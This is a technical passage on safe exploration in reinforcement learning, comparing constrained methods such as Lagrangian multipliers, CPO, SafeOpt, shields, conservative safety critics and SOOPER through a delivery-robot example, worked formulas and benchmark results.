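Suppose the short road is bad. The robot's reward counts only the minutes it saves, and its cost is the number of crashes. The company sets the limit at an average of 0.0005 crashes per trip, or 1 in 2,000. If the robot takes the short road on a fraction x of its trips, it saves x minutes and crashes 0.001x times per trip on average. The best policy within the limit is x = 1/2, so the robot can choose its road by tossing a coin before each trip.

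A Lagrangian turns the limit into a price by subtracting λ minutes for every crash above it:

$$L(x, \lambda) = x - \lambda\,(0.001x - 0.0005), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The robot chooses x to make L as large as possible, while an imaginary opponent chooses λ to make it as small as possible. If the robot exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push L down without end by raising λ. The robot therefore has to stay within the limit. Rearranging gives

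$$L(x, \lambda) = (1 - 0.001\lambda)\,x + 0.0005\lambda$$

The robot does best to take the short road every time if λ is below 1,000, and never to take it if λ is above 1,000. Taking it half the time can be the best choice only if λ is exactly 1,000. This value of λ, the Lagrange multiplier, implies that avoiding one crash is worth 1,000 minutes. For each extra crash the limit allows, the robot can make 1,000 more trips on the short road and save 1,000 minutes.

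The company counts a crash as 5,000 lost minutes, but the limit in effect treats it as only 1,000. As a result, the robot saves an average of half a minute per trip and loses two and a half to crashes. The value implied by the limit depends on how much time the robot loses by being careful, not on how much harm a crash does. If the short road saved 3 minutes, the same limit would treat a crash as 3,000 minutes. A company that knows how much harm a crash does can penalize the robot by that amount for each crash. The robot will then avoid a road where the expected harm from crashes exceeds the time saved, without any limit.

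Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed constraints as the standard way to specify safe exploration. A designer who sets a penalty for harm can't tell before training how often the agent will cause it, whereas a constraint lets the designer limit that frequency directly. They also expected safety rules to transfer between tasks better than rewards do, because a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building. One objection is that someone still has to define the cost that the constraint limits, and a mistake in it can make an agent as unsafe as a mistake in the reward. Ray and colleagues replied that algorithms can learn costs from people's judgements, as they already learn rewards.

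### Adjusting the price during training

A Lagrangian method learns the policy and the multiplier together. The agent runs its current policy π_k for a batch of trips and records its rewards and costs. The algorithm then changes the policy to earn more reward minus λ times cost, and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\}$$

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

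Suppose a batch is 10,000 trips, α is 100,000 and λ starts at zero. The robot takes the short road every time and crashes about ten times per batch. That is 0.0005 crashes per trip above the limit, so λ rises by about 50 per batch and reaches 1,000 after 20 batches. By then the robot has crashed about 200 times in 200,000 trips, twice as often as the limit allows. Once λ passes 1,000, the robot switches to the safe road, λ drops, and the robot switches back. Its average crash rate may settle at the limit, but it exceeds the limit in every batch it spends on the short road. With a larger α, λ would reach 1,000 sooner but then swing further above and below it.

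Smaller batches cause a different problem. If a batch is 1,000 trips, 37% of the batches on a bad road contain no crash. After each crash-free batch, λ falls or stays at zero, even though the robot's expected crash rate is twice the permitted rate.

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but required it to stay inside a narrower safe area. Under a Lagrangian method, the robot roughly kept to the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. The multiplier had not risen enough for this new behaviour, and the robot went far over the limit. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept simpler robots within their limits but could greatly reduce their reward. Fixed penalties were also hard to choose. With a penalty of 1, the four-legged robot ignored the safe area, and with a penalty of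 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to respect the limit, not only the last one. But the agent can't measure a new policy's expected harm without running it. Their method, CPO, predicts that harm from data on the old policy and makes only small changes, for which the prediction is fairly accurate.

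Each update starts with a batch of experience from the current policy π_k. From this the algorithm estimates the cost advantage A_c(s, a), which is how much more cost the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then returns to π_k, compared with following π_k throughout. The predicted cost of a new policy π is

$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_c(s,a)\right]$$

The average is over the states the old policy visits and the actions the new policy would choose there. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that such predictions have the same value and slope as the true quantity at π_k, so they are good approximations for policies close to π_k.

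The algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets two conditions. The policy must have a predicted cost of at most d, and it must lie in a *trust region* around the old policy, where its action probabilities differ from the old policy's by at most a set amount δ on average. CPO calculates a new multiplier at every update, which avoids the delay of gradually adjusting an old one. If no policy in the trust region meets the cost limit, the algorithm takes the step that reduces cost fastest, regardless of reward. Finally, it shortens the step if necessary until both conditions hold on the recorded data.

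The prediction can still be wrong. Achiam and colleagues prove a worst-case limit on the true cost of the new policy:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400ε. If each step costs either 0 or 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would never breach the limit if the first policy respected it, but its steps were too small to be practical. Instead, they created a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

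In the tests in "Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO), the algorithm kept the simplest robots almost exactly at the limit on expected harm and generally enforced the limit better than the Lagrangian method. CPO would have more trouble limiting rare crashes. If a robot makes 1,000 trips on a bad road without a crash, CPO will estimate the road's expected harm as zero and keep using the road.

### Safety Gym

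Ray and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI built Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing such methods. A simple point-like robot, a small car or a four-legged robot called Doggo has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Its surroundings contain danger zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The layout changes every episode, so the robot can't memorise a route. Each unsafe step adds 1 to a harm score, and the tests set a limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The three robots and three tasks, each at two levels of danger, make 18 environments.

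Besides the final policy's reward and cost, the researchers measured harm during training using the *cost rate*, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. A cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode met the limit, but a run of 10 million steps, the length used for the two simpler robots, would still include 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that a steady run can have the same cost rate as one that swings between safe and dangerous behaviour. A long run can also have a low cost rate despite a bad start.

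The table gives their averages over the 18 environments, relative to unconstrained PPO. TRPO is the unconstrained trust-region method that CPO builds on.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
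| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but gave up at least two-thirds of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward, but its excess cost was 59% of PPO's. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement called the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO". This contradicted the earlier study, although Achiam had worked on both. Ray and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors in CPO and inferred that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. They had also left out CPO's learned safety margin, which may have put CPO at a disadvantage. With Doggo, the Lagrangian agents earned about 5% of PPO's reward or less, while CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did.

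They also noted that agents with no memory of past experience have to keep having accidents to learn from them, and suggested trying methods that use a memory or a model of the environment.

### Current scores, and a limit of zero

Researchers still use Safety Gym's successors. Safety Gymnasium adds robots, tasks and algorithms. The *On-Policy Algorithms* page for OmniSafe, a library of safe learning methods, recommends Safety Gymnasium for experiments. *GUARD* (2023) is another benchmark built on Safety Gym.

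Harm during training on these tasks can be very high. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, trained five constrained methods on three Safety Gymnasium tasks for 10 million steps each. In one task, a hopping robot must stay below a speed limit. The share of training steps it spent speeding ranged from 12% for CPO to 73% for a method that replaces the multiplier with a smooth barrier at the limit.

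*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) objects to allowing any violations when a single one would be a catastrophe. It sets the limit to zero and tests 11 methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, measuring the share of episodes without a violation. The next table shows results for one of the harder tasks, in which the point robot must reach a series of goals among many hazards. C-TRPO and CUP are later relatives of CPO.

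| Method | Episodes with no violation | Average reward | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.5 | 8.7 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian | 79% | 0.11 | 17 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 | 42 |
| CUP | 15% | 7.2 | 110 |

A limit of zero worsens the weaknesses of the older methods. Cost is never negative, so a Lagrangian multiplier can only rise, and if it gets too high the agent becomes permanently overcautious. CPO has a different problem. Suppose a robot can take a road with an icy bridge, and the best policy is to take the road and wait at the bridge whenever a lorry is coming. As long as the robot sometimes fails to wait, using the road more often raises the expected cost. An algorithm that always cuts cost as fast as possible will therefore never make the robot use the road more often, even though waiting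 would make the road safe. Wagner and colleagues prove that CPO gets stuck in this way in a small example with two decisions.

Their own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed share (75% in the main tests) of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region. It uses the remaining freedom to increase reward, so the robot can keep using the road while it learns to wait. In problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version reaches zero cost if any policy can, and achieves the highest reward possible at zero cost.

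The practical version had no violations in 98% to 100% of episodes on the three easier tasks, but only 66% to 79% on the four harder ones. Other methods were sometimes safer, but on each of the harder tasks even the safest method had violations in 7% to 16% of episodes and earned negative reward. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to sparse cost signals and noisy estimates, and recommend additional safeguards when the policy is in use. When they raised the limit for the older methods to 15, those methods became much less safe on the easier tasks and earned little more reward.

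These scores are for policies after 20 million training steps. Wagner and colleagues assume training happens where violations do no harm, and they leave safe exploration outside their scope.

### What zero violation requires

Some algorithms guarantee zero violation throughout learning, meaning that no policy they use along the way has an *expected* harm above the limit. With a limit of 0.0005 crashes per trip, the robot could still crash 500 times in a million trips without violating the constraint.

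Earlier algorithms had regret and total constraint violation that both grew roughly as √K over K episodes of learning. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent can, with high probability, avoid violations altogether if it starts with a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, although its regret still grows as √K.

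The difference between the limit and c₀, called the *slack*, makes exploration possible. A robot that has never tried the short road must allow that every trip there could end in a crash. If the safe road has no crashes, a limit of 0.0005 lets the robot take the short road on 1 trip in 2,000, while a limit of zero would prevent it from ever trying that road.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm follows the safe policy until it has enough data to confirm that the policy is well within the limit. From then on, it estimates all rewards, costs and transition probabilities before each episode. It adds a margin for uncertainty to the rewards, which encourages the agent to try unfamiliar actions, and another to the costs, which keeps it from trying them too often. The agent then follows the policy with the highest inflated reward among those whose inflated cost is within the limit. The margins shrink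 as data accumulate, so more policies become available.

For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, the main part of the regret is proportional to

$$\frac{H^3\sqrt{S^3 A K}}{d - c_0}$$

Halving the slack doubles this part and roughly quadruples another part that doesn't grow with K. Rare harm requires a very small limit, which leaves very little slack. Suppose the company plans 10 billion trips, treats each one as a one-step episode in a single state, and wants 95% confidence. According to the algorithm's formulas, the robot would have to make almost 1.9 billion trips on the safe road before it could try the short one. The margin is so large because it shrinks only with the square root of the number of trips. By the rule of three, 6,000 crash-free trips on the short road would be enough to show with 95% confidence that its crash rate is within the limit.

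Liu and colleagues' second algorithm doesn't require a known safe policy, only knowledge of how low a cost some policy can achieve. It tightens the limit at first and relaxes it as the agent learns, which keeps the total violation below a constant however long the agent runs. But this total is a net figure, so an episode with an expected cost below the limit can cancel an earlier breach, which makes little sense when the cost represents a crash.

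*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger result that doesn't allow such cancelling. The agent doesn't need to know a safe policy or its cost, as long as a strictly safe policy exists. In an initial estimation phase, one algorithm proposes policies while another gives more weight to the constraints that the agent is breaching. The phase ends when the recorded costs are so far below the limits that chance is very unlikely to explain it. Picking at random one of the policies tried so far then serves as a strictly safe policy. After this phase, with high probability, every policy the agent runs stays within the limits.

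The total violation is at most the number of episodes in the estimation phase times the number of steps that each constraint covers. It doesn't grow with later use, but it can be large, because the bound on the phase's length grows with the inverse square of the best achievable slack. A slack of 0.0005 multiplies that bound by 4 million. The agent may breach its limits at any time during the phase. An agent that starts with a strictly safe policy but doesn't know its cost can avoid these breaches by running that policy until it has measured the cost. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller that prioritizes avoiding collisions and keeps to strict speed limits.

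All of these guarantees require a finite number of states and enough visits to each, so they don't apply to a robot that sees through a camera. Methods that expand outward from a region certified as safe instead infer the safety of new states from similar ones nearby.

### When the average hides the worst case

A robot that always keeps within its limit may still be dangerous, because a limit on expected harm treats rare severe harm like frequent mild harm. Eckel and colleagues argue that treating them alike can lead to riskier behaviour. Suppose a third road is so narrow that the robot scrapes the kerb on every trip and loses 5 minutes. On a bad short road, it loses 5,000 minutes once in 1,000 trips. The average loss is 5 minutes per trip on both roads, so any limit on the expected loss either allows both or forbids both.

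Financial analysts have long used measures that concentrate on the worst outcomes. The *value at risk* at level α, VaR_α, is the loss that the robot exceeds on at most a fraction α of trips. The *conditional value at risk*, CVaR_α, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of trips:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_u\,du$$

| Minutes lost per trip | Narrow road | Bad short road |
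|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 5 |
| Value at risk, α = 1% | 5 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk, α = 1% | 5 | 500 |
| Conditional value at risk, α = 0.1% | 5 | 5,000 |

The value at risk is zero on the short road because fewer than 1 in 100 trips end in a crash, so this measure makes the more dangerous road look better. The conditional value at risk includes the crashes because it averages the loss over the worst 1% of trips. On the short road, one in ten of those trips is a crash, and the average loss is 500 minutes. A limit of 100 minutes on this measure would allow the narrow road but let the robot take the short one on at most a fifth of its trips.

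*TRC* (2023) uses conditional value at risk in a trust-region method similar to CPO, and WCSAC uses it in place of expected cost in a Lagrangian method. A smaller α gives crashes more weight but leaves less data for the estimate, since the worst 0.1% of 10,000 trips is only ten trips. Eckel and colleagues ran WCSAC with α = 50%, at which the short road would have a conditional value at risk of only 10 minutes. Before the first crash, every measure in the table is zero on the short road, whatever the value of α.

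Eckel and colleagues also proposed a measure of how long an agent stays in danger during training, called the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps by the episode's length. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these values separately for each third of training. In their tests, they included only the worst 10% of batches.

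One of their tests rewards an agent for approaching the centre of a forbidden circle but adds a cost of 1 for each step inside it. On the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11 over training. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, equivalent to 10 and 25 consecutive unsafe steps in a 50-step episode. The true difference may be larger, because each CPO batch contained ten episodes and each WCSAC batch only one, and the highest of ten values tends to be higher than a single value. Yet WCSAC's final policy was safer. It almost never entered the circle, while CPO's had an average cost of 8.28, well above the limit of 5.

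A low EMCC can also be misleading. TRPO with a Lagrangian had the lowest value in the last third, 0.19, because it had settled on a short, direct path through the forbidden circle, with a final cost of 9. Eckel and colleagues recommend checking EMCC against the cost curve, which stays above the limit for such a policy. EMCC is also a poor measure of crashes because it counts how long a violation lasts, not how much harm it does. A fatal collision that lasts one step of a 1,000-step episode scores 0.001, while ten steps with one wheel on an empty pavement score 0.01.

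## Exploring outward from behaviour known to be safe

The methods in this section assume that similar actions have similar results. This lets the agent draw conclusions about behaviour it hasn't tried, whereas a constrained algorithm that treats every state separately learns nothing about a state until the agent visits it. The agent starts with behaviour already known to be safe, tests it, works out which slightly different behaviour must also be safe, and tests that next. For example, a delivery robot that is very stable at 10 km/h is probably stable enough at 11. When mistakes are permanent, any safety guarantee requires prior knowledge, which the initial safe behaviour provides.

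### SafeOpt

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It searches for the setting x with the highest score f(x), but tries only settings that score at least h. In one of their applications, the setting is a pattern of electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal cord injury, and a low score means the stimulation causes pain.

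The designer supplies at least one safe setting, called the seed, and a number L that, as in Liaw and Plaut's model of abstaining, limits how much the score can change per unit of distance. Once the algorithm knows f(x), it can therefore certify any setting x′ at a distance d(x, x′) for which

$$f(x) - L\,d(x, x') \ge h$$

Suppose the robot has to choose a speed for a road with regular ridges. It shakes most at medium speeds, but at higher speeds its wheels skim over the tops of the ridges. The score combines speed and stability, and below 2 the robot may tip over. Its true scores, which it does not know at first, are:

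| Speed (km/h) | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The seed is 10 km/h, the slowest speed available, and L is 1 point per km/h. We ignore measurement noise for now. The robot scores 5 at 10 km/h, which is 3 above the threshold, so every speed up to 13 must be safe. It scores 5 again at 13, so every speed up to 16 must be safe too. At 16 it scores exactly 2, the threshold, so neither this test nor tests at the speeds in between can show that any speed above 16 is safe.

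The robot settles on 12 km/h, with a score of 6. It never tries 25 km/h, where it would score 7, because 17, 18 and 19 are unsafe. Jumping from 16 straight to 20 would do no harm, but the robot's measurements don't rule out a very low score at 20. Sui and colleagues conclude that no safe algorithm can be relied on to find the best setting overall, and they compare SafeOpt only with the best setting it can safely reach. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) adopts a similar goal. The robot could find the better speed if the company already knew that 25 km/h was safe and added it to the seed.

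The result also depends on L. If the designer sets L to 2, the robot needs more tests and stops at 15 km/h. If the designer sets it to 0.5, the test at 13 km/h certifies every speed up to 19 km/h, and the robot may then try speeds at which it tips over.

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score at every setting, including untried ones, and gives a confidence interval for each estimate. The algorithm certifies new settings using only the lower end of the interval. If the interval at 10 km/h runs from 4 to 6, SafeOpt uses the 4 to certify speeds up to 12 km/h.

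In each round, SafeOpt considers two kinds of certified setting. A *maximiser* might be the best setting, because the upper end of its interval is at least as high as the lower end of every certified setting's interval. Testing an *expander* might enlarge the safe set. The speed of 10 km/h is an expander here, because a true score of 6 would certify speeds up to 14. The algorithm tests the maximiser or expander with the widest interval, updates the model and repeats. It can stop once the intervals of all maximisers and expanders are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

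Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe and its final choice is within ε of the best it can reach. The number of tests their guarantee requires grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving ε at least quadruples it.

Later versions relax some of the requirements. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses only the confidence intervals, without L. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) separates safety from reward and allows several safety measures at once, so a robot could have separate limits on shaking and braking distance.

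SafeOpt is of little use for choosing between the robot's two roads, because there are no intermediate roads to expand through. Its threshold also applies to an average score, so it can allow a road with rare but severe crashes, just as a limit on expected harm can.

### How wide the intervals have to be

The guarantee holds only if the true scores lie inside the confidence intervals. Sui and colleagues make each interval √β standard deviations wide on either side of the estimate, where

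$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)$$

Here t is the number of tests, γₜ measures how much t tests can reveal about f, and B limits the square of f's *norm*, a measure of its size and roughness. Even if γₜ is 1, the intervals after ten tests extend 211 standard deviations each way when δ is 5%. If the noise in each test has a standard deviation of 1, the robot would have to make about 280,000 test runs at 10 km/h before it could try 11 km/h.

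Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that valid intervals can prevent exploration completely. As far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had instead used a rule of thumb, such as a fixed number of standard deviations, and so lost its guarantee. The safety of a spacecraft or a patient would then depend on an interval that nobody has shown to be wide enough.

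Newer formulas require far fewer runs. With one from 2017 and a norm of 10, the robot would need only about 50 before trying 11 km/h. But the designer has to know an upper limit on the norm, which Fiedler and colleagues consider very difficult to derive from ordinary engineering knowledge. Setting the limit cautiously at 100 raises the number of runs to about 2,700, while setting it too low may produce intervals that miss the true score. Fiedler and colleagues' algorithm, LoSBO, keeps its safety guarantee without this limit. It still needs L, but L is easier to interpret because an engineer can at least ask how much an extra 1 km/h could change the score.

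SafeOpt also works through a list of possible combinations of settings, which becomes too long to be practical when there are many settings. Ten settings with ten possible values each give 10 billion combinations.

### Being able to return

After a test at 16 km/h, the robot can slow down to 10 km/h again. Other choices are harder to reverse. Suppose its battery lasts for 10 km and the only charger is at the depot. A street 6 km from the depot may be safe to drive on, but a robot that explores it will run out of charge on the way back.

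Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) therefore require an agent to explore only in ways that, with high probability, leave it able to recover from any state it visits. Many learning theorists assume that an agent can always get back, but here the agent has to check. Under this rule, the robot would explore no further than 5 km from the depot. Sui and colleagues note that this approach is more general than SafeOpt, but that sometimes no policy satisfies the rule, and that the algorithms are far more complicated and have no guarantee of convergence.

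Turchetta and colleagues (2016) combined the two ideas in an algorithm called SafeMDP. It adds a state to the safe set only if the evidence shows that the state is safe and that the agent can reach it and return from it through safe states. A level courtyard below a high kerb would not be added if the robot could drop into it but not climb out.

The rule can also exclude good outcomes. If the robot could move to a better depot but never return to the old one, it would have to stay where it was. In the flood, it would not cross either bridge, which would keep it out of the river but leave the customers on the far side unserved.

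### Shields and backup controllers

A shield is a blocker that uses a model of the world to decide which actions to stop. When it rejects an action, it substitutes a safe one, often from a backup controller that does something simple such as braking. The agent can learn by any method, because the shield only checks its actions just before they take effect.

Before allowing an action, the shield must check whether the backup controller could still keep the robot safe afterwards. If the shield waited until a crash was one step away, braking might no longer prevent it. Suppose the robot travels at 5 metres per second, brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, and chooses an action every 0.2 seconds. It needs 5 metres to stop and covers 1 metre before its next choice. The shield must therefore start braking when a stationary obstacle is 6 metres away.

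If ice halves the braking force, the robot needs 10 metres to stop. A shield that doesn't account for the ice still brakes 6 metres from the obstacle, and the robot hits it at about 3.2 metres per second. To be safe on ice, the shield has to brake at 11 metres. If it can't detect ice, it must also do this on dry days, and the robot will keep stopping for obstacles it could have driven closer to and steered around.

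The model must describe the worst that the robot's own brakes and steering can do and specify the limits of what other vehicles can do, but it doesn't have to predict how much reward the robot will earn. If the obstacle is a lorry that may start rolling towards the robot, 6 metres is too little even on a dry road. If the danger is a loose stone that no sensor picks up, the model can't distinguish a dangerous moment from a safe one.

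Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, replaced a hand-written model of danger with a learned one. Their agent first trained for 4,000 episodes on a 10 × 10 grid with one moving obstacle, where collisions did no harm. The researchers labelled the states from which the agent could collide within two steps and trained a classifier to recognise them. On larger grids, the agent explored freely until the classifier detected danger. A fixed policy then took over and made the agent either wait or move out of the obstacle's path.

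The agent had significantly fewer collisions than one that explored without this protection. But the classifier's 92% accuracy overstates its reliability. Its F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous states it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, was only 0.83. If it raised as many false alarms as it missed dangerous states, it missed about 17% of the dangerous states. The new grids also had to work like the old one. The obstacle moved only up and down in all of them, so the classifier never had to recognise danger from the side.

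### Conservative safety critics

Without a model or a harmless place to train one, an agent can estimate danger from its own failures. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated agent a *safety critic*, a neural network that estimates the chance that an action leads to failure. The agent's only information about danger is a signal that a failure has just happened.

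An ordinary estimate of risk could easily be too low for actions the agent has rarely tried, so the critic is trained to overestimate it. Besides fitting the recorded failures, the training raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. An action that the policy favours but the agent has seldom tried therefore gets a higher risk estimate than the evidence alone would suggest.

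Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and asks the critic for an estimate. If the estimate is above a threshold, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The threshold is

$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat{V})$$

where χ is the permitted chance of failure per episode and V̂ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, an action must have an estimated risk of at most 0.0002. If the recent failure rate was above the limit, the threshold is negative, so no action passes and the agent always takes the apparently safest one.

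The critic also enters the policy update, which otherwise resembles that of CPO. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each update, with high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is at most

$$\chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ζ is the sampling error, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, and the last term is the worst-case prediction error that CPO also has. A large enough overestimate cancels that error. With the paper's experimental settings, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 0.1 cancels it only if the new policy's actions change the risk by at most about 0.007 on average in any state. In the worst case, Δ would have to be 28, which is impossible when the critic's output can't exceed 1. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee a low failure rate at every update.

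The experiments give better evidence that the method helps. They used five simulated tasks. A point robot and a car each had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without pushing it out of bounds in another, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The experiments compared the conservative critic with a standard algorithm with no constraint, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 per failure, CPO, and a critic that measures uncertainty by comparing 20 networks. The conservative critic reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and the agents earned similar or higher rewards. CPO and the 20-network critic also reached almost no failures, but later in training.

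The agent has to fail a few times to learn what failure looks like, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that zero failures is impossible if it learns only from its own experience. Even with the limit set to zero, the agent failed quite a few times early in training, while the critic was inaccurate. The failure rate fell below the limit after about 500 episodes. Stricter limits reduced failures but also slowed the growth in reward. In the car task, giving the critic 1,000 steps already labelled as safe or unsafe made failures much rarer, so a little outside knowledge can replace some of the failures the agent would otherwise have to learn from.

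On the short road, the critic would offer little protection. At first it might overestimate the risk, because the road is unfamiliar. But every trip without a crash adds data that lower the estimate, and more than a third of robots on a bad road make 1,000 trips in a row without a crash. By then the overestimate could have disappeared.

### Exploring with a safe policy to fall back on

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a whole policy that is safe but performs poorly. Engineers can train this *policy prior* in an inaccurate simulator or on old recordings, as long as they make it cautious enough to allow for the resulting errors. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, uses the prior as a backup and as a starting point for learning a better policy.

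At every step of an episode, SOOPER adds the cost the agent has already incurred to a cautious estimate of what is still to come. The new policy may take its proposed action a in state s only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q(s, a) < d$$

where c is the cost so far, d is the limit for the episode, and Q is the estimated cost of taking the action and then following the prior. If the condition fails, the prior acts instead. Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 6. Ignoring discounting, it may take an action if the estimated cost of that action and everything after it is 3, but the prior takes over if the estimate is 5.

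The estimate comes from a group of neural networks that predict what will happen next. Where their predictions differ, there is model uncertainty, so SOOPER adds a penalty to the expected cost. As data accumulate, the differences shrink and the new policy can act more often.

Between episodes, the agent practises inside the learned model, where it can try dangerous actions without causing harm. There the algorithm treats uncertainty in the opposite way, rewarding the agent for going where the networks disagree, because it can learn most there. A practice run ends whenever the prior would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would then earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior when it can safely earn more reward without it.

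Unlike SafeOpt, SOOPER doesn't keep an explicit list of safe settings, but it also has to expand the range of behaviour known to be safe. The best policy may look unsafe at first simply because the model is uncertain about it, so the agent may have to collect data in places with little reward to show that a better route is safe. Earlier algorithms often did this in a separate phase before pursuing reward, and could perform arbitrarily badly during that phase, whereas SOOPER explores and pursues reward at the same time.

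Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs keeps its expected cost within the limit. Over N episodes, its regret against the best safe policy is at most proportional to

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

where Γ measures how much the agent can still learn about the environment from the data it collects. Regret per episode approaches zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. Even if Γ grew only as a logarithm, and ignoring constants, the bound would be worse than no bound at all until about 10 billion episodes. The agents in the experiments learned vastly faster than that.

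The proof assumes that the world changes smoothly, that the noise has a known form, and that the model's uncertainty is reliable. It also assumes that from *every* state the prior incurs no more cost than the best safe policy would. This last assumption is strong because the new policy will take the robot to states the prior would have avoided, and the prior must be able to recover from them.

### Results in simulation and on a real car

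In the main experiments, Wendl and colleagues trained priors for five simulated tasks with slightly wrong physics, such as a pole of the wrong length, and then let the agents continue learning with the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, and on each it earned at least about as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit. The comparison included SAILR, which also falls back on a backup policy, and two standard constrained methods that do not guarantee safety during learning.

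SOOPER also worked when a simulated agent saw only small greyscale images, and when the prior came from 2 million recorded steps instead of a simulator. It stayed within the limit under random disturbances of up to an eighth of each control's full range, although the proof does not cover such noise.

The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior came from a simulator based on basic physics. Over five repetitions, the car learned to earn roughly twice as much reward as the prior and never exceeded the cost limit. In a second version, the prior came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved while staying within the limit.

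These results are stronger than those of most constrained methods, which often exceed their limits while learning. But the limit applies to the average cost, which in simulation was usually measured over 128 runs, so individual runs could exceed it. The race car's cost depended on how fast it hit a tyre, so a gentle touch added little to it. Wendl and colleagues leave two harder problems for future work: guarantees about particular states, such as never hitting a person, and learning without resets between episodes.

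Without the prior, learning cautiously would have taken far longer. One test halved the size of the goal from 0.3 to 0.15, making it harder to find. An agent that began with the old policy and used it as its backup learned the new task well. With a hand-written braking controller as the backup instead, the agent was still safe but learned more slowly. Agents that had to learn the task from scratch did not master it within 200 episodes, whichever backup they had. The old policy saved time because it already steered roughly toward the goal, whereas braking only prevents a collision.

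A more cautious cost estimate made violations less likely but slightly reduced reward. An intermediate bonus for exploring uncertain places worked best. When the bonus was too small, the safe set hardly grew, and when it was too large, the agent spent too many episodes collecting information that didn't increase its reward.

### Conservative bandits

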